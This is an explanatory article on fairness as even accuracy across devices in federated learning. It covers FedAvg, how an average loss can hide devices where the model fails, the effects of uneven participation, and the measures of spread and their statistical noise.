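# Fairness as even accuracy across devices in federated learning

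## What is federated learning, and what does fairness across devices mean?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, such as phones, sensors, banks or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. Researchers call each party a client or a device, even when it is a whole hospital. In the standard design, each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a single shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. They worked at Google, which later trained Android keyboard features this way. Apple built a similar system for Siri and its own keyboard, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning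 from federated data*. Other groups have used the method on hospitals' medical records and banks' payment data.

A shared model rarely works equally well for everyone who uses it. Some researchers treat this as a question of fairness, and call a model fairer when its accuracy differs less from device to device. This definition comes from *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* by Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019, final version 2020). *Fairness in Federated Learning* by Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on bias and fairness in the field and found that the dominant definition of fair performance is a smaller variance across devices.

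### Why the data stays on the device

McMahan and colleagues developed federated learning with phones in mind. What people type on their phones is useful for training a model that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages. It is also better training data than anything a company could gather elsewhere, because people chat differently from how they write Wikipedia articles. Nobody has to label the data, since the correct next word is whatever the user typed next. Hospitals more often have legal reasons for using federated learning. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts the sharing of patient records. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a briefing from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), also recommends the approach where regulation makes pooling data impractical.

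Keeping the raw data on the device protects privacy only partly. McMahan and colleagues point out that with a simple model that counts words, the changes a phone sends back can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Operators therefore often add random noise, or use cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of many devices' changes. Both measures also limit what the server can learn about how well the model works on any one device.

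Daly and colleagues describe a more recent system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, in which training data leaves the phone. Phones encrypt the data and upload it to sealed server hardware that runs only programs listed in a public log. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had already changed Google's definition of federated learning, replacing the requirement that raw data stay local with privacy principles. The new system still fits one model to many people's data, so the question of fairness still applies, but it changes whose data is included. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally.

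### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It starts from a model with arbitrary parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the model's predictions) and repeats the following round.

1. The server picks a random subset of the eligible devices. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
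2. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the devices it picked.
3. Each of these devices works through its own data in small batches. After each batch $b$ it nudges the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on that batch: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error score, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The device may go through its data several times. It ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, where $k$ is the device's number.
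4. The devices send their versions back.
5. The server averages them, giving a device with more examples a larger say, and the average becomes $w_{t+1}$, the starting point of the next round.

Suppose three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples send their parameters to the server. The server multiplies the parameters by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and adds the results. (McMahan and colleagues write this sum over all devices in their pseudocode, but only the selected devices send parameters, so an implementation has to rescale those devices' weights to add up to one.) Li and colleagues use a variant in which the server applies the weights in step 1, by drawing devices with more data more often, and then takes a plain average.

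Letting each device take many training steps before it sends an update reduces communication, which is the main bottleneck when devices have slow connections. McMahan and colleagues tested this on next-word prediction with 10 million social-media posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a device. FedAvg reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds. A baseline in which each device computes one gradient per round needed 820 rounds to reach the same accuracy.

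*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes for phone applications: 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 100,000 to 10 million participating devices in total, out of a population that may run to billions. Most phones that run a model may never have helped to train it.

### What the training minimises

FedAvg is a procedure for making one number small. The number is an average of the devices' errors:

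$$\min_w f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k F_k(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, which are the same for every device, and $m$ is the number of devices. The local loss $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error score on device $k$'s data. If that device holds $n_k$ examples and $\ell_j(w)$ is the error score on example $j$, then $F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \ell_j(w)$. The weight $p_k$ sets how much device $k$ counts. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

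Someone has to choose the weights. Li, Talwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning*, name two natural options. One is $p_k = n_k/n$, where $n$ is the total number of examples on all devices. Every example then counts the same, and a heavy user's phone counts for more than a light user's. The other gives every device the same weight, $p_k = 1/m$. (Their survey prints this as $1/n$, but only $1/m$ makes the weights add up to one.)

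The choice of weights can matter a good deal. For example, one phone might have 900 examples and a local loss of 0.2, while another has 100 examples and a local loss of 1.0. The same model has an average loss of 0.28 if each example counts equally and 0.60 if each phone counts equally.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues treated 31 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays as devices and used the ordinary objective to train a model to predict the next character in a role's lines. The roles vary greatly in length. The model was right on 51.1% of all test characters, but its accuracy averaged over roles was 61.4%. The second figure is higher, so the model must on the whole have done better on the short roles than on the long ones, even though the long ones had more weight in training. A large share of the weight therefore does not guarantee a device good results.

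Neither weighting requires accuracy to be even across devices. Li and colleagues warn that weighting by $n_k/n$ may favour devices with a lot of data. The model may instead favour the most common kind of device if the weights are $1/m$.

### Loss and accuracy, training data and test data

The objective uses losses, but the fairness definition uses accuracy. Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. Loss also depends on how confident the model was. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.01 if that probability was 99%, about 0.67 if it was 51%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. When there are only two possible answers, the 99% and 51% cases both count as correct, so two devices can have the same accuracy and quite different losses. Training uses loss because it changes smoothly with the parameters, which gives the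 algorithm a direction to move in, whereas accuracy stays the same until an answer flips between wrong and right.

The other gap is between the data used to train the model and data it has not seen. Li and colleagues randomly split each device's data into 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings (the validation data) and 10% for the final test. In the Shakespeare experiment, the ordinary model scored 72.7% on the training lines but 51.1% on the test lines. A method can therefore even out the devices' training losses and still leave their test accuracies far apart, and only the test accuracies indicate what a user can expect.

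### How devices differ

Devices differ in the amount, kind and difficulty of their data, which researchers call heterogeneity. If every device instead held a random sample of the same pool of data, differences in accuracy between devices would mostly be due to chance. Among users of a keyboard model, for example, some type all day and others send a message a week. Certain emoji are common in one age group and almost absent in another. After the same few words, different people usually type different next words, because habits and regional speech differ. When the same input has different right answers on different devices, a single model that sees only the input can't be right on all of them. Avent and colleagues note that some form of personalisation (a separately adapted model for each device) may then be essential.

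Taik and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed created artificial heterogeneity by splitting standard datasets, such as images of handwritten digits, among simulated devices. Fewer than 10% tested their fairness methods on data from the field of application, so their results on evenness may not fully carry over to real networks.

The two usual kinds of network also differ greatly. A phone network may have millions of members, but only a fraction are available at any moment, often at night in their own time zone. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones selected for a round to drop out of it. The server can't single out a particular phone, and a given phone will probably take part in training a model only once. A federation of hospitals may have as few as two members, though dozens or hundreds are more usual according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*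 (2021). The hospitals are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and each may hold far more data than a phone.

This affects what even accuracy can mean. Ten hospitals can compare and discuss their accuracy figures after every round. With ten million phones, nobody can follow each one, so any statement about the spread in accuracy has to rest on a sample. Bad predictions on a phone normally affect the person who supplied the data. In a hospital they affect the patients, and the hospital-wide figure can be good even when the model does badly for some of them.

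### Fairness as uniform performance

Li and colleagues define fairness informally. Let $a_k$ be a model's accuracy on the test data of device $k$. The fairer of two models is the one whose accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are more uniform, which they judge mainly by variance. This definition compares models but sets no threshold above which a model counts as fair. They say that identical accuracy on every device would not be a sensible goal, because the data varies so much across devices.

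By this definition alone, a model that is right half the time on every device is fairer than one whose accuracy ranges from 80% to 95%. Li and colleagues guard against this by seeking more uniformity at the "same (or similar)" average accuracy. In their experiments, they looked for the setting that reduced variance the most while changing the average by no more than 1%. Much of the moral case for uniformity depends on this condition, since hardly anyone would want uniformity without it.

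This idea of fairness comes from wireless networks. An operator who maximises total traffic may leave some users with almost no service, so engineers developed rules that trade a little total traffic for a more even share. Li and colleagues propose treating the shared model as a similar resource, meant to serve its users. They adapt one of those rules into a training objective, q-FFL, that gives more weight to devices with high loss. The analogy is helpful but loose, because bandwidth that one phone uses is unavailable to the others, whereas every device can run a full copy of the model at once. The devices share one set of parameters, and they compete only where the values that suit one device's data are bad for another's.

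Accuracy is a natural thing to distribute fairly in these applications. Keyboard users want correct suggestions, whereas loan applicants want approval, and fairness in lending is often about who gets it. Avent and colleagues suggest that fairness in settings like the keyboard could mean "equal access to effective models", which is close to what Li and colleagues measure.

### Other things called fairness

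Fairness has several other meanings in federated learning, and *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) lists seven in all. Selection fairness concerns which devices take part in training, and it need not mean equal probabilities, because devices differ in their capabilities and data. Contribution fairness matches rewards to what each device added to the model, and two related notions deal with how long participants wait for payment. Good-intent fairness minimizes the largest loss of any group, an aim closely related to even accuracy. Group fairness requires similar treatment across protected attributes such as race or sex. Some of these aims conflict. Reward-based fairness accounts for almost a third of the papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed, and some of its schemes deliberately give low contributors a weaker model, which widens the spread in accuracy that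 Li and colleagues want to narrow. Classifications also differ. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same notions, but groups q-FFL with methods for scheduling devices and bandwidth instead of with those for model performance.

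## How can a low average loss hide devices on which the model fails?

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time on every device, while another is always right on four fifths of the devices and always wrong on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 80%, but the second is useless to one device owner in five. The average loss that standard federated learning minimises can hide the same problem, because many different sets of local losses give the same average and the objective does not distinguish between them.

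Large gaps do occur with real data. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary model on data from a network of vehicle-detecting sensors. It was right 87.3% of the time overall but only 43.0% of the time on the tenth of the sensors where it did worst, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the task's two possible answers.

### A worked example

Take 100 devices and a model with a single parameter, $w$. On ninety of the devices the local loss is $w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. On the other ten it is $(1-w)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$. If every device counts equally, the average loss and its derivative are

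$$f(w) = 0.9\,w^2 + 0.1\,(1-w)^2, \qquad f'(w) = 1.8\,w - 0.2\,(1-w) = 2w - 0.2.$$

The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.1$, where its derivative is zero. Each of the ninety devices then has a loss of 0.01, each of the ten has a loss of 0.81, and the average is 0.09.

The derivative also shows why the solution lies so close to $w = 0$, the value that suits the majority. Each of the ninety devices contributes a slope of $2w$, and each of the ten contributes $-2(1-w)$. At $w = 0.1$ these slopes are 0.2 and −1.8, so the two groups' totals are 18 and −18, which cancel. Because the ten devices are outnumbered nine to one, they balance the majority only where their slope is nine times as steep, and with these loss functions a steep slope means a high loss.

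As the minority shrinks, the average loss falls but the minority's own loss rises. If a share $p$ of the devices is unusual, the minimum is at $w = p$, where the average loss is $p(1-p)$ and the loss on the unusual devices is $(1-p)^2$. With one unusual device in 100, the average is about 0.01 and that device's loss is 0.98. The minority can do even worse under other loss functions. With $|w|$ and $|1-w|$ in place of the squares, the average is lowest at exactly $w = 0$, the same value as if the unusual devices were left out of training.

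The example assumes that no single value of $w$ suits every device. A real model has far more parameters and can often fit two kinds of device at once, provided their inputs differ enough for it to distinguish them. How much a good average hides therefore depends on how far the devices' data conflict, and on several features of training that can make the result more uneven. The table applies some of these to the example, one at a time.

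| Change to the example | Where the cause lies | Resulting $w$ | Loss on each of the ten | Average over all 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objective | 0.100 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| Each of the ninety has ten times as much data, and weights follow data size | Objective | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Each of the ninety takes ten local steps per round, and each of the ten takes one | Algorithm | 0.017 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
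| The server cuts every device's gradient to a size of at most 0.2 | Algorithm | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| The server uses the median update instead of the mean | Algorithm | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Five of the ten never take part | Participation | 0.053 | 0.90 | 0.092 |

The average stays between 0.09 and 0.10 throughout, so someone who watched only that number would barely notice any of these changes.

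### Causes in the objective

When devices are weighted by data size and the ten devices hold little data, they get only about 1% of the total weight. If the server also uses those weights to compute the average loss, it gets 0.011 instead of 0.09, so training appears to have gone much better even though the ten devices' loss is higher. Equal weights bring $w$ back only to 0.1, because the ninety similar devices still outweigh the ten.

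Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, look at the problem one step at a time. Let $g_k$ be the update from device $k$ and $g$ the averaged update, which the server multiplies by a step size $\eta_g$ and subtracts from the parameters. The step changes the device's loss by roughly

$$-\eta_g \,\langle \nabla F_k(w),\, g\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. Since $g_k$ is roughly a multiple of the device's own gradient $\nabla F_k$, a negative inner product between $g_k$ and $g$ means that the step will probably raise that device's loss. Wang and colleagues call this a conflict, and their method replaces the average with a step that avoids it.

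In the example, all 100 devices have a loss of 0.25 at $w = 0.5$. One step of size 0.1 along the averaged gradient moves $w$ to 0.42. The average loss falls to 0.19, while the loss on the ten unusual devices rises to 0.34. The algorithm is working correctly, because the step lowers the average. Sampling makes the conflict between the two groups more erratic. If the server draws ten of the 100 devices at random for each round, about a third of the rounds include none of the unusual ones, and in those rounds every sampled device moves $w$ toward 0.

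### Causes in the algorithm

FedAvg doesn't always minimise the average loss it is meant to. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that it can favour a device with a large dataset in two ways. The server gives the device a larger weight, and the device also takes more steps before sending its update, because with a fixed batch size, more data means more batches in each pass.

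The weights in the table are equal, which isolates the second effect. Suppose each local step moves $w$ a tenth of the way to the device's own best value. A device that takes ten steps covers about 65% of the distance, and a device that takes one covers 10%. Repeated averaging then settles at $w = 0.017$. Even the average loss is worse there than at $w = 0.1$, so the extra harm to the ten devices comes from the algorithm alone.

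Privacy protection can have a similar effect. The usual method is differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one participant. The system shrinks every update that exceeds a set size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the average. A device that the model serves badly tends to send a large update, so clipping affects it most. In the example, the ten devices have a slope of 1.8 at $w = 0.1$, and a limit of 0.2 removes eight ninths of it while leaving the majority's slope unchanged. The noise is meant to hide a single participant's contribution, but it also tends to hide the contributions of a handful of similar participants, even though it doesn't push $w$ in any particular direction.

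Some systems take the median of the updates, parameter by parameter, so that a few malicious devices can't distort the model. This also limits the influence of honest but unusual devices. In the example, the median always equals the majority's update, so the ten devices have no influence.

### Devices that rarely or never take part

A device that never sends an update can't influence the model. *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2021) distinguishes uneven participation caused by differences in hardware and connections from that caused by differences in how often devices are present or drop out.

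Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, measured both with records from 136,000 phones. For one week, a keyboard app logged when each phone was charging, locked or on wi-fi. The researchers then simulated federated training in which a phone could take part only at times when, according to its log, it was available. By the time the model reached its target accuracy, more than 30% of the phones had never taken part, and the most active 30% had done 81% of the computation. When every phone was always available, the most active 30% did 54%. On average, 11.6% of the phones selected for a round failed to deliver an update. Slow hardware caused most of these failures, but the phones' changing availability skewed participation and reduced accuracy more than slow hardware did.

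The Japanese keyboard model that Google trained the old way had a similar problem on live phones. Daly and colleagues report that, of the phones that were available but contributed nothing, 20.5 million never received a training task and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours.

Uneven participation need not make accuracy uneven, though. Yang and colleagues also trained a next-word model on text that people had typed in the same app. When every phone was always available, average accuracy was 8.15%, and the worst tenth of phones had 2.33% or less. With realistic availability, the average fell to 7.47%, but the cutoff for the worst tenth fell only to 2.27%. Accuracy became slightly more even, with the variance across phones dropping from 19 to 16.2 squared percentage points. The same happened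 on images of handwritten characters, where the researchers had assigned the logs to the data at random. The absent phones there held no special kind of data, so their absence mostly just reduced the amount of training data.

Leaving devices out of training does more damage when they hold a particular kind of data. *Papaya* (2021) describes a production system at Meta and tests it by training a next-word model on millions of phones in the field. A common way to save time is to invite more phones than a round needs and discard the updates from the slowest. The slowest phones were mostly those with many training examples, presumably because more examples take longer to process. Discarding their updates raised the model's perplexity by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so the loss rose by about 0.43. Discarding slow phones therefore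 hurt devices with a lot of data, even though weighting by data size would be expected to favor them.

Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) also found a link between hardware and data in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, which followed 53,253 phones of 178 models on one operator's network in a European capital for two weeks. They sorted the models into three tiers by age, price and computing speed. Owners of high-tier phones moved around more, over a wider area, and their movements dropped less at weekends. High-tier phones averaged 155 points in their daily traces, against 99 for low-tier phones, and made up 48.5% of the sample, against 22.1% for the low tier. Both differences give the high tier more weight in training. Low-tier phones were also slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods. The true differences in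 data volume are probably larger, since the researchers kept only phones with at least ten active days and 120 records.

Zanella and colleagues then trained a model that predicts a phone's next location, simulating three large participants that each pooled many phones. Balancing the tiers across these participants reduced the disparity in errors between tiers by up to 34% without lowering accuracy. Their measure compares tiers, so it gives little information about the spread among individual phones. The result does suggest that the mix of devices in training accounted for part of the disparity, and that the disparity could be reduced without changing the objective.

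Hardware can also alter the data directly. *SimDeep* (2025) compared five phones held back from validation, all at the same locations, in a test of indoor positioning. FedAvg's accuracy dropped substantially, most of all on cheap or less common handsets. A rare phone may therefore be an unusual device like those in the 90/10 example, even if its owner behaves like everyone else.

### How large the gaps are

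There is little published field data on accuracy for individual devices. The figure from *Papaya* comes from live phones, but it is a relative change for one part of the population. Daly and colleagues tested an English keyboard model live with 3.5 million phones in each arm. They compared the arms on measures such as typing speed but did not report how results varied between phones. Two other studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Zanella and colleagues, used records from real phones but simulated the training. Most other estimates come from public datasets that researchers divide by author or user.

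One such dataset consists of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, trained an ordinary FedAvg model on 350 writers. Its average accuracy was 75.3%, but it reached 99.4% on the best tenth of the writers and 35.7% on the worst tenth. Each writer had only about 23 test images on average, so some of this spread is chance. The same researchers also split a standard set of photographs among 100 artificial devices, and accuracy on the best and worst tenths differed by less than three percentage points. An artificial split can therefore make the problem look much smaller than it is among real people.

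Low accuracy doesn't always mean that a device would do better without the shared model, since its data may be hard for any model. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, were among the first to directly compare a shared model with models trained on each user's data alone. They took 80,000 Reddit users with 150 to 500 posts each and trained a shared next-word model, plus a separate model for each user on that user's posts. The shared model was less accurate than the user's own model for 7,377 users, or 9.2%.

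Protective measures made this much worse. The share of users who would have done better alone rose to 21.2% with clipping and noise for privacy, and to 52.2% with the median in place of the mean. Yet average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the first case and 2.8 in the second. The worked example gives reason to expect this pattern of a small change in the average, concentrated on people whose writing is unusual.

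Iacob and colleagues later got a very different count from the same kind of data. They also used 80,000 Reddit users, and compared the shared model with users' own models on about 18,500 of them. Only 53 users, or 0.3%, would have done better alone. But the users' own models were easy to outperform, since they were right just 4.5% of the time on average, against 18.6% for the shared model. On the handwriting data, where the writers' own models averaged 46.3%, 16 of the 350 writers would have done better alone. The share of users whom federated learning leaves worse off evidently depends heavily on how well they could train a model themselves, and neither Reddit figure is a reliable estimate for real keyboards.

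### Pretrained language models

Many developers now start from a model pretrained on a large body of general text and use federated learning only to adapt it. Such a model might serve unusual devices better, because it depends less on training on other devices' data. In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) tested this on a small scale by comparing DistilBERT, a pretrained model with 66 million parameters, with TextCNN, a network of 2.7 million parameters trained from scratch. They adapted DistilBERT with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

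The experiment used ten simulated devices and one random seed. The researchers divided 120,000 news articles on four topics among the devices, using a parameter $\alpha$ to control how evenly each topic was spread. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the split was extremely uneven, and one device had 118 articles while another had 34,742. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on tweets labelled as positive or negative.

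| Data | $\alpha$ | TextCNN: average / worst device | DistilBERT: average / worst device |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.1 | 86.6% / 54.5% | 80.8% / 30.7% |
| News | 0.5 | 95.6% / 91.9% | 93.6% / 92.3% |
| News | 1.0 | 94.9% / 89.3% | 93.1% / 93.1% |
| News | 5.0 | 97.8% / 94.7% | 91.3% / 91.3% |
| Tweets | 0.1 | 63.2% / 0.0% | 61.7% / 18.6% |
| Tweets | 1.0 | 89.6% / 76.4% | 81.1% / 81.1% |

Naseer and Shoaib conclude that pretraining lowers accuracy on the worst device when the data is extremely uneven and raises it otherwise. The claim about extremely uneven data rests on a single split of the news articles, and the results on the tweets suggest the opposite. The two models also used different optimisers, and TextCNN made five passes over each device's data per round while DistilBERT made one. DistilBERT's accuracy on the worst device was 20.5% after 20 rounds and 30.7% after 50, and it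 was still fluctuating, so more training might have narrowed the difference between the models.

The gaps of exactly zero are also doubtful evidence of fairness. The researchers scored each device on a common test set, keeping only the classes that occur in the device's own data. Any two devices that hold every class therefore get the same score, whatever the model. That could explain DistilBERT's zeros, but then TextCNN should also have had no gap on the same split. At $\alpha = 5$ on the news data, DistilBERT scored 91.3% on every device, which is lower than TextCNN's accuracy on its worst device.

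Naseer and Shoaib also tried giving small devices more weight when averaging DistilBERT's added parameters. At the stronger of two settings, the device with 118 articles counted about 17 times as much as the one with 34,742. After 20 rounds, accuracy on the worst device was 17.4%, compared with 20.5% under ordinary weights. That difference is within the range of the fluctuations, but there was no sign of the improvement one would expect if weighting by data size were the main cause of the gap. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that the majority's updates overwrite what the small device has learned, though they didn't test this directly.

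These results show that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a usable model on every device, though they may not hold for large models, since DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is tiny beside the language models of 2026. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that such failures may also go unnoticed. They call it "fairness collapse" when the combined model's performance varies far more between devices than the performance of the pretrained model it started from. Detecting this requires results from individual devices, which the server often lacks. Oh and Bui classify possible failures and review twelve benchmarks but run no new training experiment, so how often fairness collapse happens remains unknown.

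## How is the spread of accuracy measured, and how much of it is noise?

There are several ways to measure how uniform a model's accuracy is across devices, and they sometimes rank two models differently. Researchers also have to estimate each device's accuracy from a limited number of test examples, and the errors in those estimates make devices look more different than they are. On one of the four datasets that Li and colleagues used to test q-FFL, more than half of the reported variance is probably this kind of noise.

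### The main measures

Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be a model's accuracies on $m$ devices and $\bar a$ their mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(a_k - \bar a)^2$$

The variance is measured in squared percentage points ("squared points" below), and its square root, the standard deviation, is in ordinary percentage points. Some researchers divide by $m-1$ instead of $m$, which makes little difference unless there are very few devices. Worst-10% accuracy is the mean accuracy over the tenth of devices where the model does worst. A simpler alternative is the gap between the mean and the lowest accuracy.

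Jain's index comes from a 1984 report on computer networks:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{m\sum_k a_k^2}$$

Jain's index $J$ equals 1 when all accuracies are the same. If a model is equally accurate on a share $s$ of the devices and always wrong on the rest, $J = s$.

Li and colleagues report two more measures in their appendix. The cosine measure is the angle between the vector of accuracies and a vector of ones, which is 0° when all accuracies are equal. The entropy measure divides each accuracy by the total, $p_k = a_k / \sum_j a_j$, and computes $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is highest, at $\ln m$, when all accuracies are equal.

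Suppose model A has accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 50% on five devices, and model B has 50%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 30% on the same five. Ten percent of five devices is less than one device, so the table uses accuracy on the worst device instead of worst-10% accuracy.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 40% | A |
| Variance | 250 | 80 | B |
| Standard deviation | 15.8 points | 8.9 points | B |
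| Gap between mean and lowest | 30 points | 10 points | B |
| Accuracy on the worst device | 50% | 30% | A |
| Jain's index | 0.962 | 0.952 | A |
| Angle (cosine measure) | 11.2° | 12.6° | A |
| Entropy (at most 1.609) | 1.588 | 1.584 | A |

Model B is less accurate than model A on every device, and yet it has less than a third of the variance.

### Why the measures disagree

The disagreement between variance and Jain's index comes from the mean. The average of the squared accuracies is always $\bar a^2 + V$, so dividing the top and bottom of Jain's formula by $m^2$ gives

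$$J = \frac{\bar a^2}{\bar a^2 + V} = \frac{1}{1 + V/\bar a^2}.$$

For model A this is $1/(1 + 250/6400) = 0.962$. Jain's index therefore depends on how large the spread is relative to the mean. If every accuracy halves, the variance falls to a quarter and Jain's index stays the same. The cosine is the square root of Jain's index, so the two rank models in the same order. Entropy is also a relative measure, and it usually gives a similar ranking.

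Accuracies of 20% and 10% are as far apart as 90% and 80%, but in the first case one device is right twice as often as the other, and a relative measure reflects this. But relative measures give different results for accuracies and error rates. If two devices have accuracies of 99% and 95%, Jain's index is 0.9996 for the accuracies and 0.69 for the error rates of 1% and 5%. The variance is 4 squared points for both.

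Jain's index also has little room to vary when accuracy is high. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) compared its training method with ten others on three image datasets. In the easiest setting, Jain's index was between 0.9948 and 0.9981 for every method. This narrow range corresponds to standard deviations from 7.2% down to 4.4% of the mean.

Two models with the same mean accuracy and the same variance can differ in worst-10% accuracy. Suppose model C is right 84% of the time on each of nine devices and 44% of the time on a tenth, while model D is right 68% of the time on each of five devices and 92% of the time on each of the other five. Both have a mean of 80%, a variance of 144 and the same Jain's index, but accuracy on the worst tenth of devices is 44% for C and 68% for D. Someone who cares mainly about the devices on which a model fails would prefer D.

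Such disagreements also occur in published results. In one experiment on synthetic data, Li and colleagues varied $q$, which sets how much extra weight q-FFL gives to devices with high loss. Raising it from 2 to 5 improved the variance from 410 to 369 but worsened the other measures: average accuracy fell from 74.7% to 67.2%, worst-10% accuracy fell from 32.2% to 30.0%, and the angle rose from 15.6° to 16.3°. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, so the example mainly shows that the choice of measure can decide which setting looks best.

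### Low spread with low accuracy

A model that is always wrong has a variance of zero, because its accuracy is zero on every device. In practice, a model with low average accuracy can also have low variance, because accuracy can't fall below zero and so can't be far below the average on any device.

Irshaid and colleagues compared methods including AFL (agnostic federated learning), which trains for the devices with the highest loss. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, among 100 simulated devices and tested three degrees of heterogeneity at two participation rates. AFL had the lowest standard deviation in all six settings, but its average accuracy ranged from 5.64% to 14.55%, while the highest averages ranged from 18.33% to 36.47%.

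AFL also had the lowest worst-10% accuracy in every setting, though it tied with another method in one. With the mildest heterogeneity and the higher participation rate, AFL averaged 14.55% over all devices, while the most accurate method reached 27.70% on its worst tenth of devices. By Jain's index, AFL was the least even method in four of the six settings and the second least even in the other two. AFL's models therefore rank at opposite ends depending on whether one divides the spread by the mean, as Jain's index does.

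Irshaid and colleagues conclude that a low standard deviation is meaningful only when average accuracy is competitive. Jain's index would have revealed the problem here, but it doesn't always do so, since a model with 10% accuracy on every device gets a perfect score. Reporting the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst 10% of devices alongside the spread is safer than relying on any single measure of evenness.

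### Different quantities under one name

Papers on fairness across devices also measure the spread of different quantities. Even within Li and colleagues' paper, the main results concern accuracy on test data, while the formal definitions in the appendix concern the devices' losses.

Results can also differ between training and test data. When Li and colleagues chose each Shakespeare role with equal probability in training, the variance of training accuracy was 32, compared with 56 under q-FFL. On test data the order reversed, with 71 for equal sampling and 54 for q-FFL. They suggest that equal sampling overfits to devices with few examples. The test figures varied a lot between runs, so the reversal is uncertain, but under equal sampling, accuracy was clearly much less even on test data than on training data.

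*FEDABOOST* (Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari, 2025) uses the variance of F1 scores on held-out data. The F1 score for a class combines the share of examples assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's examples that the model finds. It can differ greatly from accuracy. If 95% of a device's examples belong to one class and the model always answers with that class, its accuracy is 95% but its F1 score for the other class is zero. The paper reports a variance of 0.0279 on handwritten characters, with scores running from 0 to 1, which would be 279 on the percentage scale that Li and colleagues use.

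In *FairGFL*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied devices whose data partly overlap, such as banks that share some customers. In their motivating experiments, they measured the variance and entropy of training loss. On ordinary image and text data, more overlap reduced the variance but left the entropy roughly unchanged. They take this as a sign that overlap does little harm to fairness on such data. But the losses also fell substantially. If every device's loss falls by the same proportion, the variance drops and the entropy stays the same, so the smaller variance may reflect lower losses rather than more even ones.

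The measure in Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues (2025), in *Clust-PSI-PFL*, departs furthest from the usual meaning. Under the heading of client fairness, they take each device's distance from perfect accuracy and average it over the devices:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} |a_k - 1| = 1 - \bar a$$

This is just the average error rate, so a method can improve on it without making accuracy any more even across devices. A model with 80% accuracy on every device scores 0.20, and so does model A in the table above. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also report the standard deviation of these distances, which equals the standard deviation of accuracy and does measure spread.

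Because of these differences, if one method "improves fairness by 20%" and another by 30%, readers usually can't tell from those figures which gives more even accuracy.

### Why small test sets inflate the spread

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every device, and each device has 20 test examples. The model will get 16 right per device on average, but by chance it will get 18 or 19 right on some devices and only 13 or 14 on others. The measured accuracies will differ even though the true accuracy is the same on every device.

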